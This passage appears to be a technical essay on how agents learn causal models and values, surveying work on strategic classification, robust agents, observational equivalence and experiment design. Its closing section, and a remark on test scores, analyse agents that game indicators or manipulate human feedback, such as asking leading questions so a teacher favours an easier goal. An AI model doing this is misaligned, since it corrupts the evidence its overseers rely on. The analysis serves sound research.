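Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study how people respond to a rule for judging them. In their main example, a software company filters job applicants with a classifier, $f$, which scores each applicant's features, $x$. An applicant can change those features by $a$ at a cost of $c(a; x)$, and chooses

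$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; f(x + a) - c(a; x)$$

If the classifier rewards contributions to open-source software, applicants will contribute more. This makes them better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more. Miller and colleagues call the average change in the target $Y$, here engineering skill, the improvement that the classifier incentivizes:

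$$I(f) = E[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - E[Y]$$

If $I(f)$ is positive, the classifier incentivizes improvement. Otherwise it incentivizes gaming.

A posterior-mean agent is in the applicant's position, and the average of its hypotheses acts as the classifier. In the earlier example, the agent raises the indicator to 5 but value still averages 0, so by this definition the averaged hypothesis incentivizes gaming.

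Scoring people only on causes of the target is one way to try to avoid gaming, but a classifier that uses only an effect of the target can also incentivize improvement. Suppose study ($X$) raises knowledge ($Y$), and knowledge raises a test score ($Z$), both one for one and with independent noise. The classifier uses only $Z$. People can change $X$ and $Z$ directly, by amounts $a_X$ and $a_Z$. If the effort required is $\tfrac12(a_X^2 + a_Z^2)$, they raise the score directly by 1 without studying more. If it is $\tfrac12(a_X^2 - a_X a_Z + 1.25\,a_Z^2)$, raising both together takes less effort than raising the score alone, so they also raise study by 0.5, which raises knowledge by 0.5. Manheim's mixtures of metrics work for a similar reason.

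Now consider a designer who wants a classifier that incentivizes improvement. The designer has the joint distribution of the features and the target, and knows what each change costs people. Suppose that some procedure always turns this information into a classifier with positive $I(f)$, or returns "Fail" if none exists. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with such a procedure could also find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. They start from the graph's skeleton, which shows the variables that have a direct link but not which way each arrow points. For a link between $X_i$ and $X_j$, the steps are:

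1. Treat $X_j$ as the target and the other variables as features.
2. Set the costs so that people can change $X_i$ for nothing, while changing any other feature costs more than the best possible score is worth.
3. Run the procedure.
4. If it returns a classifier, point the arrow from $X_i$ to $X_j$. If it returns "Fail", point the arrow the other way.

If $X_i$ influences $X_j$, some change to $X_i$ will raise the average of $X_j$, and a classifier can reward people for making that change. (The classifier in the proof also receives an unaltered copy of $X_i$, so it can fit the reward to each person's starting point.) If $X_j$ influences $X_i$, no change to $X_i$ can affect $X_j$, because that would require a loop in the graph. One run per link is therefore enough to determine the direction of every link. For the software company, a run with skill as the target would show whether contributions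 build skill or result from it.

The designer can have the same information whichever way the causal arrow points, but the correct output depends on the arrow's direction. So no procedure can always be right using only that information. To always be right, a procedure also needs causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment or an assumption.

The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it doesn't cover cases like the barometer when air pressure is unseen. It also applies only to a procedure that is always right, including when it returns "Fail". Without such a procedure, a company could still find a good hiring rule by luck, or try several and measure the skill that results. Miller and colleagues write that their results "are not hardness results per se", because the only barrier they find is the familiar one that the available data can't answer some causal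 questions.

They also find that an assumption other researchers had made about costs already includes much of the causal structure. The assumption is that a change has zero cost if it doesn't raise the target, and otherwise has a higher cost the more it raises the target. In a linear model with ten features, you could work out which features cause the target, and whether each raises or lowers it, from just 20 numbers: the costs of raising and of lowering each feature by one unit.

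### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes good decisions in many altered versions of its environment. The agent observes some variables, makes a decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Before it decides, someone may change the environment by an intervention, $\sigma$, and the agent knows which one. An intervention might set a variable to a constant, add 3 to it, or swap true and false. It might also choose between several such changes at random, with known probabilities. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, and they require this loss to be at most $\delta$ under every such intervention:

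$$E^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; E^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for all } \sigma$$

Here $\pi_\sigma$ is the policy that the agent follows under $\sigma$, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best one.

They prove that, in almost all environments that meet two conditions, an observer who knows the utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model from these policies alone. The model covers every variable that influences utility, directly or indirectly, even those the agent can't observe. The reconstruction is exact when $\delta$ is 0, and when $\delta$ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to $\delta$, though the observer may miss some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

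Ashton's dog can illustrate the proof. Suppose the dog's only decision is whether to wear a coat. It gets 1 for wearing a coat in the rain or no coat in the sun, and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to find $p$, the chance of sun when the pressure is high, just by watching the dog's decisions.

1. The observer tells the dog that someone has set the pressure to high. The dog leaves its coat at home.
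2. The observer looks for an intervention that would change this decision, and finds that making it rain does so.
3. The observer combines the two. With probability $q$ someone sets the pressure to high, and with probability $1 - q$ someone makes it rain. The chance of sun is now $pq$, so the dog should leave its coat at home only if $pq$ is at least 0.5.
4. The observer varies $q$ and finds that the decision changes at $q = 5/9$. So $p$ is 0.5 divided by 5/9, which is 0.9.

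The same method with low pressure gives a 0.1 chance of sun. Since the two settings give different chances, pressure affects the weather. In the general proof, the observer repeats this for each variable while holding others fixed, which recovers the arrows and the probabilities.

If the dog is allowed some regret, it might change its decision slightly too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.05, the observer's estimate of $p$ could range from about 0.86 to 0.95. A cause that changed the chance of sun by only two percentage points could then go unnoticed.

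Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden variables that could be 0 or 1. They reconstructed the causal model from simulated policies and measured how the errors in the graph and the probabilities varied with the regret bound, using random guesses for comparison. The experiment checks that an observer can carry out the reconstruction, but it is not evidence that agents trained in practice satisfy the bound.

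"Learned" in their title also has a weak meaning. They show only that the agent's policies, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. A table listing the right policy for every intervention would satisfy the theorem, so the agent need not contain a graph or reason about causes.

One of the two conditions on the environment is that no single policy is best under every distribution of the variables. Without it, an agent could do well under all of them without knowing anything about the environment. The other is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that utility depends on. The dog's coat satisfies this condition because it doesn't change the weather, but an agent that teaches pupils or treats patients violates it. Richens and Everitt adopted this condition mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected that others could remove it.

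"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of another variable but not its average. Miller and colleagues have to exclude the same kind of case. The exclusion matters little, because a cause that never changes any option's expected utility makes no difference to what an agent should do.

The theorem also assumes that the agent already succeeds. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't achieve this kind of robustness.

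### Agents that change what matters

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect the variables that matter. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the algorithm. It assumes that the agent is optimal under every intervention and that the observer knows the utility function, which variables the decision directly affects, and how it affects them.

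In one example, an agent runs a sprinkler to keep the grass wet. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain affect the grass, and recovers only how often it rains in each month. But a posterior-mean agent that acts on an indicator most needs to know how its own action affects value, which this version of the theorem largely takes as given.

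The assumption is weaker for decisions made over several steps. The algorithm treats the agent's previous action as another environment variable, so it can recover that action's effect on the next state. The observer then needs to know in advance only the effects within the same step.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes another approach to actions that change the environment. The agent observes the state of its environment exactly, and its regret has to be low only on average over a set of goals. For each goal, the agent bets on whether a certain result will follow at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, before taking an action $n$ times in a given state. If $n$ is 100 and the agent bets on "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 29 and on "at most $k$" from 30 upwards, its bets imply that the action produces the result with a probability of about 0.3.

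Nayebi proves that the average error of probabilities recovered in this way is at most

$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret, as a share of the best achievable success rate. An analyst can choose any $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.5, which fixes the constants $t_\gamma$ and $c(\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.25$ they are about 1.73 and 0.67, so 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 1% give an error of at most about 0.03, apart from the small last term. With a single attempt the bound is useless, and Nayebi notes that such short-sighted goals don't require an accurate model.

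The recovered probabilities describe what each action leads to, provided that choosing an action is an intervention. They don't generally show how variables within the same state affect one another, so they are closer to the memorized list of actions than to a causal graph. They also don't show counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

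An agent that can't observe value can't observe the whole state. When part of the state is hidden, low regret no longer guarantees that an observer can recover the underlying probabilities. Nayebi proves instead that the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that its goals test.

### Implications for uncertainty about value

Richens and Everitt, and Ceriscioli and Mohan in the workshop version, take the utility function as given. This matters because a choice depends on both beliefs and preferences. Suppose the observer doesn't know how much the dog minds getting wet. The dog gets 1 for going without a coat in the sun, as before, but $r$ for wearing one in the rain. It now changes its decision where

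$$pq = \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

A change at $q = 5/9$ is consistent with $p = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, but also with $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.8$. The observer could find $r$ by setting the weather directly and varying the proportions of sun and rain. This method requires someone to be able to set the variable that matters, which is possible for the weather in the example but not for what a pupil has learned.

A robust agent must know the causes of whatever its utility function measures, which may not be value. If the function measures test scores, low regret requires the agent to know what causes high scores, including both learning and altered answer sheets. Such an agent could have an excellent causal model and use it to cheat more effectively. If the function measures the reading on a barometer, the theorem doesn't require the agent to know anything about the weather, because the weather doesn't cause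 the reading.

The results are more encouraging for an agent that is uncertain between several utility functions over complete outcomes. As long as the weights are fixed, their average is also a utility function:

$$\bar U(\omega) = \sum_i w_i\, U_i(\omega)$$

The theorem also applies to this average. An agent that gives a weight of 0.7 to pupils' knowledge and 0.3 to their friendships would have to understand the causes of both. One causal model would be enough for both hypotheses, because Richens and Everitt's converse shows that the same model can be used with any utility function over the same variables. Uncertainty about value may add variables to the model, but averaging does not prevent good decisions once the agent has that model.

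An agent can also average over causal uncertainty. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that doesn't know how its environment has shifted. It keeps probabilities for combinations of the current state and possible shifts, and uses these probabilities to plan.

None of this explains how the agent should weight its value hypotheses or how evidence should change those weights. Richens and Everitt explicitly leave out changes to the utility function.

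### Agents with few options

One objection to all of these arguments is that real agents don't face every possible intervention. An agent that only chooses among a few actions in a fairly stable environment should need far less than a full causal model.

The theorems are consistent with this. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would reveal only part of the causal model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more precise for agents that must infer from experience which environment they are in. If two environments require incompatible actions in a state that any near-optimal agent is likely to reach, the agent's memory must distinguish them there. The agent can treat two environments as one if the same actions are near-optimal in both, however much their causal structures differ.

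An agent can need much less causal knowledge than a full causal model contains. A model of ten variables with two values each may need as many as 1,023 probabilities, while an agent with five actions needs only five expected values. But a correlational hypothesis provides none of those five, so it is still inadequate.

A list of each option's results is also practical only when there are few options. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of ten steps has almost ten million possible sequences, too many to try. To predict the result of a new sequence, it has to combine what it knows about individual steps, which works only if their effects carry over from one sequence to another. The list also goes out of date if other people change their behaviour in response to the agent, as they do in Lucas's argument.

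Designers can reduce an agent's need for a causal model by restricting what it may do. For example, a school might let its agent choose only among five teaching programmes that the school has already tried in randomly chosen classes. The agent would not need a causal model of education, provided that someone had measured what pupils in those classes learned and not just their scores.

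## What observational data cannot settle

The school could rely on randomized trials, but many agents start with only records of cases in which nobody set the indicator on purpose. Suppose such an agent holds causal value hypotheses, and its records include the value that went with each reading. Can it tell from the records which hypothesis is right?

### Three models of the same data

In the earlier worked example, the indicator and value each had variance 2, and their covariance was 1 because a hidden common cause influenced both. Two other models produce the same variances and covariance. In all three models, every variable has mean 0 and all the noise is normal.

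| Model | Equations | Variances of the independent parts | $E[V \mid do(X = x)]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | $X = Z + \varepsilon_X$, $V = Z + \varepsilon_V$ | 1 each for $Z$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_V$ | 0 |
| X causes V | $V = 0.5X + \varepsilon$ | 2 for $X$, 1.5 for $\varepsilon$ | $0.5x$ |
| V causes X | $X = 0.5V + \varepsilon$ | 2 for $V$, 1.5 for $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

In the second model, the variance of $V$ is 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2 and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The third model is its mirror image. The means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution of two variables, so the three models predict the same passive observations. But they predict different results when the agent sets $X$.

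Under Bayes' rule, any passive data $D$ leave the probability of each model $M$ unchanged, so $P(M \mid D) = P(M)$. An agent that initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to "X causes V" still assigns it 0.2 after a million passive observations.

This assumes that the agent already knows the slopes and variances in each model. If it has to learn them, its prior over those numbers can lead it to favor one model over another. Statisticians can avoid this with a prior that gives equivalent models the same score. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (Zemplenyi and Miller, 2021) uses such a prior.

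Other models fit the data as well as these three do. Suppose that $X = Z + \varepsilon_X$ as before, but $V = bX + cZ + \varepsilon$, so that the indicator affects value and shares a cause with it. If $b = 1$, $c = -1$ and the noise variance is 1, the joint distribution of $X$ and $V$ is unchanged, but raising $X$ by one unit raises value by one unit, twice the observed slope. If $b = -0.25$, $c = 1.5$ and the noise variance is 0.375, the joint distribution is again unchanged, but raising the indicator lowers value. The observed correlation therefore doesn't determine even the direction of the effect.

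### Markov equivalence

Records of further variables can help, because causal graphs differ in which variables they make independent. Suppose the agent also has records of a variable $W$ that is directly linked to both $X$ and $V$, and that there are no hidden common causes. Leaving aside a direct link between $X$ and $V$, there are four possible graphs:

- X → W → V
- X ← W ← V
- X ← W → V
- X → W ← V

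In the first three graphs, $X$ and $V$ generally correlate, but they are independent among cases with the same $W$. No amount of passive data will distinguish these three by their correlations, although setting $X$ changes $V$ only in the first. In the last graph, $X$ and $V$ are independent overall but generally correlate among cases with the same $W$. The restaurants had this structure, with location and food both affecting survival. Records of every restaurant that ever opened, including those that closed, would be enough to rule out the other three graphs.

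Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional and unconditional independences. Zemplenyi and Miller note that observational data alone can typically narrow the graph down only to an equivalence class. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 such classes.

An agent may not have to choose one graph from a class. *Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (Toth, Lorch and colleagues, 2022) points out that the data can settle whether a particular arrow exists if every graph in the class includes it or none does. Hidden variables make things worse, though, because a model containing a variable that isn't in the records, like the common-cause model above, can fit the data as well as either arrow.

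### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: what one observes, what happens under an intervention, and counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died would have lived with a different treatment. The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one level doesn't determine the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero under any smooth distribution over models.

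Observational data alone can never settle the effects of every intervention, because every causal model has a rival that assigns the same probabilities to all passive observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. If the variables depend on each other, the rival model can explain the whole dependence by a hidden common cause. If they are independent, the rival can include an effect that doesn't show up in the observational data.

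For example, suppose that two hidden coin tosses determine each patient's type, and that patients take a treatment only if the coins match:

| Patient's coins | Takes the treatment | Recovers | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, tails | Yes | No | No |
| Heads, tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, heads | No | No | Yes |

If half of patients take a treatment and half of each group recovers, the records fit a model in which the treatment does nothing and recovery is independent of who takes it. They also fit a model in which the treatment would help only the patients who never take it, and treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. A posterior-mean agent could therefore overlook a useful indicator because it doesn't correlate with value, as well as pursue a useless one that happens to correlate.

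The theorem shows that causal inference needs assumptions as well as data, not that it is impossible. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) includes the same requirement in its description of the field. Ibeling and Icard, who proved the original theorem with two others, argue in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) that assumptions strong enough to license causal inferences are "statistically unverifiable in principle", which would mean the agent cannot check them against the data. Their formal corollary concerns the step from experiments to counterfactuals. For passive data, they cite the result that observation alone can never determine a causal model unless some models are excluded in advance.

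### When passive data are enough

One such assumption is that the agent has measured all the common causes. The aspirin survey recorded how severe each headache was, so a modeller could compare people with equally severe headaches. In the worked example, an agent that observed $Z$ could conclude that setting $X$ is useless if it knew that $Z$ came before both $X$ and $V$ and that there was no other common cause.

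Another assumption concerns the shape of the noise. Ibeling and Icard cite the result that passive data can identify every model in which the effects are linear, the noise is not normal, and there are no hidden common causes. For example, let $X$ be the roll of one die and $V$ the total when a second die is added, so that $X$ causes $V$. For every $X$, the difference $V - X$ is a fair roll from 1 to 6. In the other direction, the spread of $X$ depends on $V$. If $V$ is 12, $X$ must be 6, but if $V$ is 7, $X$ can be anything from 1 to 6. A linear model in which $V$ causes $X$ would need noise with the same spread at every $V$, so these data rule it out. With normal noise, the spread is constant in both directions, so it can't show which variable is the cause.

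But the dice example also shows how much depends on the assumption about hidden causes. Suppose somebody rolls both dice out of sight, writes the first number on a card and announces the total. If $X$ is now the number on the card, the records are the same as before, but changing the card doesn't change the total.

Curved relationships can also identify the direction. Toth and colleagues use models in which each variable is a smooth, nonlinear function of its causes plus independent normal noise. The true graph in these models is almost always identifiable if there are no hidden common causes. Knowing how much independent noise each variable has can also identify the direction, even when everything is linear and normal. If both variables have equally large noise, the effect must vary more than the cause, because it adds variation from the cause to its own noise. In the worked example, $X$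 and $V$ vary equally, so this assumption would rule out both arrows and leave the common cause.

Toth and colleagues warn that assumptions such as linearity are often hard to falsify, so a modeller who relies on them risks getting the wrong graph. An agent that is fully confident in such an assumption will become certain of whatever graph the assumption implies. The agent would do better to assign a probability to the assumption as well as to the graphs.

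### Averaging over causal models

If the agent can't identify the causal model, it can still average over the models it considers possible. The correct average is

$$E[V \mid do(X = x), D] = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\; E[V \mid do(X = x), M]$$

This is the posterior-mean agent's rule with causal value hypotheses. It differs from the average that failed earlier only in the last factor, which now describes the intervention.

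Let $p$ be the probability of "X causes V" among the three models in the first table. The other two predict no effect, so the average is $0.5px$. With the same subtraction of $x^2/20$ as before, the agent maximizes $0.5px - x^2/20$. It therefore sets $X$ to $5p$ and expects a net gain of $2.5p^2 - 1.25p^2 = 1.25p^2$. The result depends on which model is true:

| $p$ | Sets X to | Expects | Gets on average if X causes V | Gets on average if not |
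|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.31 | +0.94 | −0.31 |
| 0.8 | 4 | +0.80 | +1.20 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −1.25 |

The last row matches the original agent, which used the average slope of 0.5 and in effect treated the observed slope as causal with certainty. Averaging over causal models lets the agent hedge in a way that averaging over correlational ones couldn't, because the causal models predict different effects of the action.

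Given the agent's beliefs, this choice is the best one available. If $p$ is 0.2, a loss of 0.05 with probability 0.8 and a gain of 0.45 with probability 0.2 average to a gain of 0.05. But passive data can't correct $p$. Two agents who have the same million records but start with $p$ at 0.2 and 0.8 will keep setting $X$ to 1 and 4 respectively, and neither can use the records to show that the other is wrong.

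Whether the agent does well therefore depends on how good its prior is. Suppose it meets many indicators, all with the statistics of the example, and gives each a probability $p$ of causing value. If a fraction $f$ of them do, its average gain is $2.5pf - 1.25p^2$, which is positive when $f$ is more than half of $p$. With $p = 0.2$, the agent gains 0.05 per indicator if one in five is a cause, breaks even if one in ten is, and loses 0.025 if one in twenty is. So a rough prior is good enough here, though this depends on the penalty for interfering growing with the square of the change.

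The number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so the average is hard to compute when there are many. Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, train a neural network to estimate the average directly. They repeatedly draw a graph and a set of mechanisms from a prior, simulate passive data, and then simulate an intervention in the same system. The network receives the passive data and the planned intervention, and learns to predict the result. With unlimited training examples and a large enough network, the best possible predictions equal the Bayesian average.

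Dhir and colleagues first tested the network on two variables with linear effects and normally distributed noise, where they could calculate the right answer. With more observational data, the network's predictions approached the correct Bayesian average, but they did not approach the true effect when the data could not identify which variable caused the other. Adding five samples from real interventions reduced this error, and further samples reduced it more.

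A test with three variables shows why measuring common causes matters. The network's error shrank as the passive data grew when the third variable was a measured common cause or lay on the path from the intervention to the outcome, but it levelled off above zero when the common cause was hidden.

In larger simulations, the network predicted better than several other methods, including one that uses only a single graph. On real measurements of 11 proteins, it did about as well as the strongest alternative. Its prior comes from its training simulations. A network trained on only one family of mechanisms did worse on another family, and training on both nearly removed the gap.

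### A limit for every observational learner

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that, in the worst case, even a cleverer learner cannot get around the dependence on the prior. They define a model's error as the share of allowed interventions for which it predicts the wrong result. Among all the models that fit the data perfectly, let $d$ be the largest share of interventions on which any two disagree. For any learner that only observes, at least one of these models would, if true, give the learner an expected error of at least $d/2$.

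If two models make different predictions for 40% of interventions, any third set of predictions must differ from at least one of them on 20% or more. More data lower this limit only if they rule out some of the models. The same reasoning applies to numerical predictions. At $X = 5$, one model in the worked example predicts 2.5 and the others predict 0, so any forecast is off by at least 1.25 under at least one of them.

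The theorem holds even if the learner knows which variables directly influence which. The remaining uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs that never occur naturally but that an intervention can create.

Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrate this with images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. The ink varies from green to red, and in the observed images small digits are greenish and large ones reddish. A rule based only on colour therefore gives every observed image the same label as the rule based on shape.

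Standard image-recognition networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited one digit at a time, and the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. Labels based only on colour differ from the shape-based labels just as often, so the networks had learned the colour rule. Testing on more unedited images couldn't have revealed this, because both rules give the same label to every one of them.

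When one digit in ten had a random colour, the disagreement fell to 3% as the training set grew. A little natural variation was enough to make more data useful again. But in the three models of the worked example, every reading of $X$ already occurs with every level of $V$, so variation of that kind wouldn't help, and something has to vary $X$ independently of its usual causes.

### What an experiment is worth

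Suppose that the agent could learn for certain, before acting, whether $X$ causes $V$. With probability $p$ it would find that it does, set $X$ to 5 and gain 1.25. Otherwise it would leave $X$ alone and gain nothing. It therefore expects $1.25p$ with the experiment and $1.25p^2$ without it, so the experiment is worth

$$1.25p - 1.25p^2 = 1.25\,p(1 - p)$$

At $p = 0.2$, the experiment's value is 0.2, four times what the agent expects to gain without it. The value is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is about 0.31, and it is zero for an agent that is already certain, even if the agent is wrong.

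A real experiment also lowers the agent's expected payoff while it runs. If the agent sets $X$ to 5 nine times and averages the values that follow, it will mistake one answer for the other in fewer than one in 400 such experiments. At $p = 0.2$, each trial has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75, compared with 0.05 from its usual choice. The nine trials therefore reduce its expected payoff by 7.2 in total, far more than the information is worth for one decision. If the agent will face the same choice more than 36 times afterwards, the experiment increases its total expected payoff.

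The agent's ordinary choices can also serve as experiments. With $p = 0.2$ it already sets $X$ to 1. If it kept doing so, about 225 decisions would separate the two average values as well as the nine trials, with no extra loss of value. An agent that starts with $p = 0.02$ sets $X$ to only 0.1 and would need about 22,500 decisions. A sceptical prior therefore protects the agent from large losses but slows the learning that could correct that prior. All of this assumes that the agent sees the resulting value and that the experiment doesn't corrupt the record of it.

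### Which experiment to run

When an agent has to choose between several possible experiments, Zemplenyi and Miller propose picking the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the causal graph the most. They show that, with enough repetitions, the information an experiment provides is approximately the entropy of its answer, which measures how uncertain the answer is beforehand. The best experiment therefore splits the remaining probability most evenly among its possible answers, like a good question in the game of Twenty Questions.

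This rule can favour the wrong experiment for an agent that has to act. Give "X causes V" a probability of 0.2 and the other two models 0.4 each, and suppose that the agent could also set $V$ directly in a laboratory:

| Experiment | Splits the probability | Information about the model | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X and observe V | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.20 |
| Set V and observe X | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.03 |

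Setting $V$ gives more information about the graph, but mostly about whether $V$ causes $X$ or the two share a cause. The agent would leave $X$ alone in either case.

Active Bayesian causal inference, the method of Toth and colleagues, addresses this. The user first specifies a causal query, which may be the whole graph, one arrow, or the effect of a particular intervention. The method keeps a probability distribution over causal models, works out what it implies for the query, runs the experiment expected to be most informative about the query, and updates the distribution. If the query is whether $X$ causes $V$, setting $X$ provides 0.72 bits and setting $V$ only 0.17, so the method correctly selects the experiment that sets $X$. In simulations, it learned such queries from fewer samples than methods that tried to learn the full graph. However, the value of information also depends on whether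 the agent can use it. The 0.72 bits are worth 0.2 in this example but would be worth nothing if interfering with $X$ were prohibitively expensive.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Khanzadeh and colleagues use experiments for a different purpose, which is to certify predictions about interventions that nobody has run. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep every model that fits the data.
2. Find the cheapest allowed intervention on which two of the remaining models disagree.
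3. Run it, and discard the models that predicted the wrong result.
4. Stop when no allowed intervention below a chosen cost separates the models that are left.

If the original set contained the true model, that model is still in the set at the end. Every remaining model agrees with it about all the allowed interventions below that cost, so it no longer matters which model the agent uses. For continuous variables, the models agree to within a small tolerance.

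The test checked whether each of 18 networks, trained on the digit task or built for it, responded to shape, colour or a mixture. It used ten images for each network, and the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. Whenever the network's true mechanism was among the candidates, the certificate was correct for every allowed edit, in all 1,728 runs.

All the candidate models assumed that an internal unit representing the pointer digit determines which of the other two digits the network uses. This was false in three of the networks, where a separate pathway selected the digit and changing the unit had no effect. In the tests that allowed changes to the unit and the largest range of interventions, 97% of runs ended with an invalid certificate. The procedure tests only the points on which the candidates differ, so it did not test their shared assumption that the unit mattered.

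An agent that looked only for disagreements among the three slopes in the first worked example would likewise see little reason to test whether raising the indicator raises value.

The remedy is to run some interventions at random, including ones whose results seem certain. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of the invalid certificates. In general, if the remaining models are wrong about a fraction $\rho$ of the allowed interventions, an agent needs about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random checks to find an error with probability $1 - \beta$. A 95% chance of catching models that are wrong about 5% of the interventions takes about 60 checks. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the true model is in the pool, and if the models fail, the agent still has to come up with a better hypothesis.

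### Learning from one's own interventions

Ashton's experiment with the dog and the barometer is early evidence that a reinforcement-learning agent may face these problems even though it intervenes all the time. DQN pressed the button to get a high reading, while A2C learned to wait. DQN is an "off-policy" algorithm, meaning it can learn about one strategy from experience gathered under another, whereas A2C is "on-policy".

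Ashton ran a second version in which the pressure usually stayed the same from one period to the next, so the weather outside the window gave the dog a second clue. With the pressure hidden, DQN still pressed the button after every low reading in eight of its ten runs. In the other two, it pressed unless the barometer and the weather both pointed to sun. DQN's average reward was 0.87, compared with 3.58 for A2C.

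Ashton suspected that DQN failed partly because its memory lacked previous actions and partly because off-policy updating can credit one strategy with another's results. He thought adding previous actions to the algorithm's input might fix this. A2C's success surprised him, and he left open whether it was specific to this problem.

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but related experiments fit parts of his explanation. *Learning Causal Models Online* (2020) describes a learner that detects misleading features by tracking how their relation to the outcome changes over time. Storing the data in a large memory and drawing from it in random order destroyed the information the learner needed.

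In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DQN had to learn Atari games from a partly obscured view, using recorded play by a demonstrator that could see more. In one case, only the demonstrator could see the opponent's position, which made that position a hidden common cause of the demonstrator's moves and their results. Adding the recordings made DQN learn worse. The dog would have the same trouble learning from records of the lodger's presses. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) similarly attributes many of the misleading correlations in off-policy learning to experience from an old strategy.

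On-policy learning can also fail to identify what causes an outcome. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a system that recommends articles and learns from clicks. The system observes the effects of its own recommendations. But if the articles people click on during training always have clickbait headlines, it may learn to recommend clickbait, because its trials never separate the effect of the headline from that of the rest of the article.

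## When the agent can influence the evidence about value

Even with better trials, the article recommender would still record clicks, when what matters is whether the articles were worth reading. Most agents similarly learn about value through indirect evidence such as approval, ratings or reports. Value affects this evidence, but so do other things, including what the agent does to the people who provide it.

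Suppose a school's agent compares two teaching programmes by tossing a coin for each class and asking parents to rate the results. One programme ends with a party for the parents. Write the rating as $Y = V + B$, where $B$ is everything in it that doesn't come from value. Then

$$E[Y \mid do(a)] = E[V \mid do(a)] + E[B \mid do(a)]$$

The trial correctly estimates the left-hand side, but it can't separate the two terms on the right. If pupils learn equally well under both programmes and the party adds 1 to the average rating, the agent will conclude that the programme with the party is better by 1. A second survey to check the first would produce another rating with its own $B$, so an experiment on value still yields only an indicator of it.

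Even the wording of a question can affect what people report. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared pieces of behaviour under a reward function known to the researchers. When the researchers changed the question, the share of answers favouring the piece with the higher total reward rose from 54.8% to 65.2%. They wanted the answers to fit the model used to interpret them, but an agent could change its questions for other reasons.

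### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's proposal to average over a pool of utility functions comes from *Learning What to Value* (2011). It requires the designers to specify what counts as evidence about the right function. Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and $h_{\text{now}}$ the history so far. The agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{\text{now}}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

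This rule uses the weights that the agent will have at the end of each possible history, whereas the posterior-mean agent's rule uses its present weights. This gives the agent a reason to ask questions, but may also give it a reason to produce evidence for whichever utility function is easiest to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identified this as a difference between learning values and learning facts, because an agent's present values can motivate it to manipulate how it learns new ones.

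Suppose an agent has to fill a spare hour at a school with swimming or music, and gives each a probability of 0.5 of being better for the pupils. Providing swimming is worth 10 if it is the better activity, but providing music is worth only 4 if it is better, because the school has few instruments. Providing the worse activity is worth 0.

The agent can ask a teacher which activity is better. If it asks neutrally, the teacher names the better activity 80% of the time. If it asks a leading question, the teacher says "swimming" 95% of the time, whichever activity is better. The agent predicts both rates correctly, but it treats every answer as 80% reliable, even an answer to the leading question.

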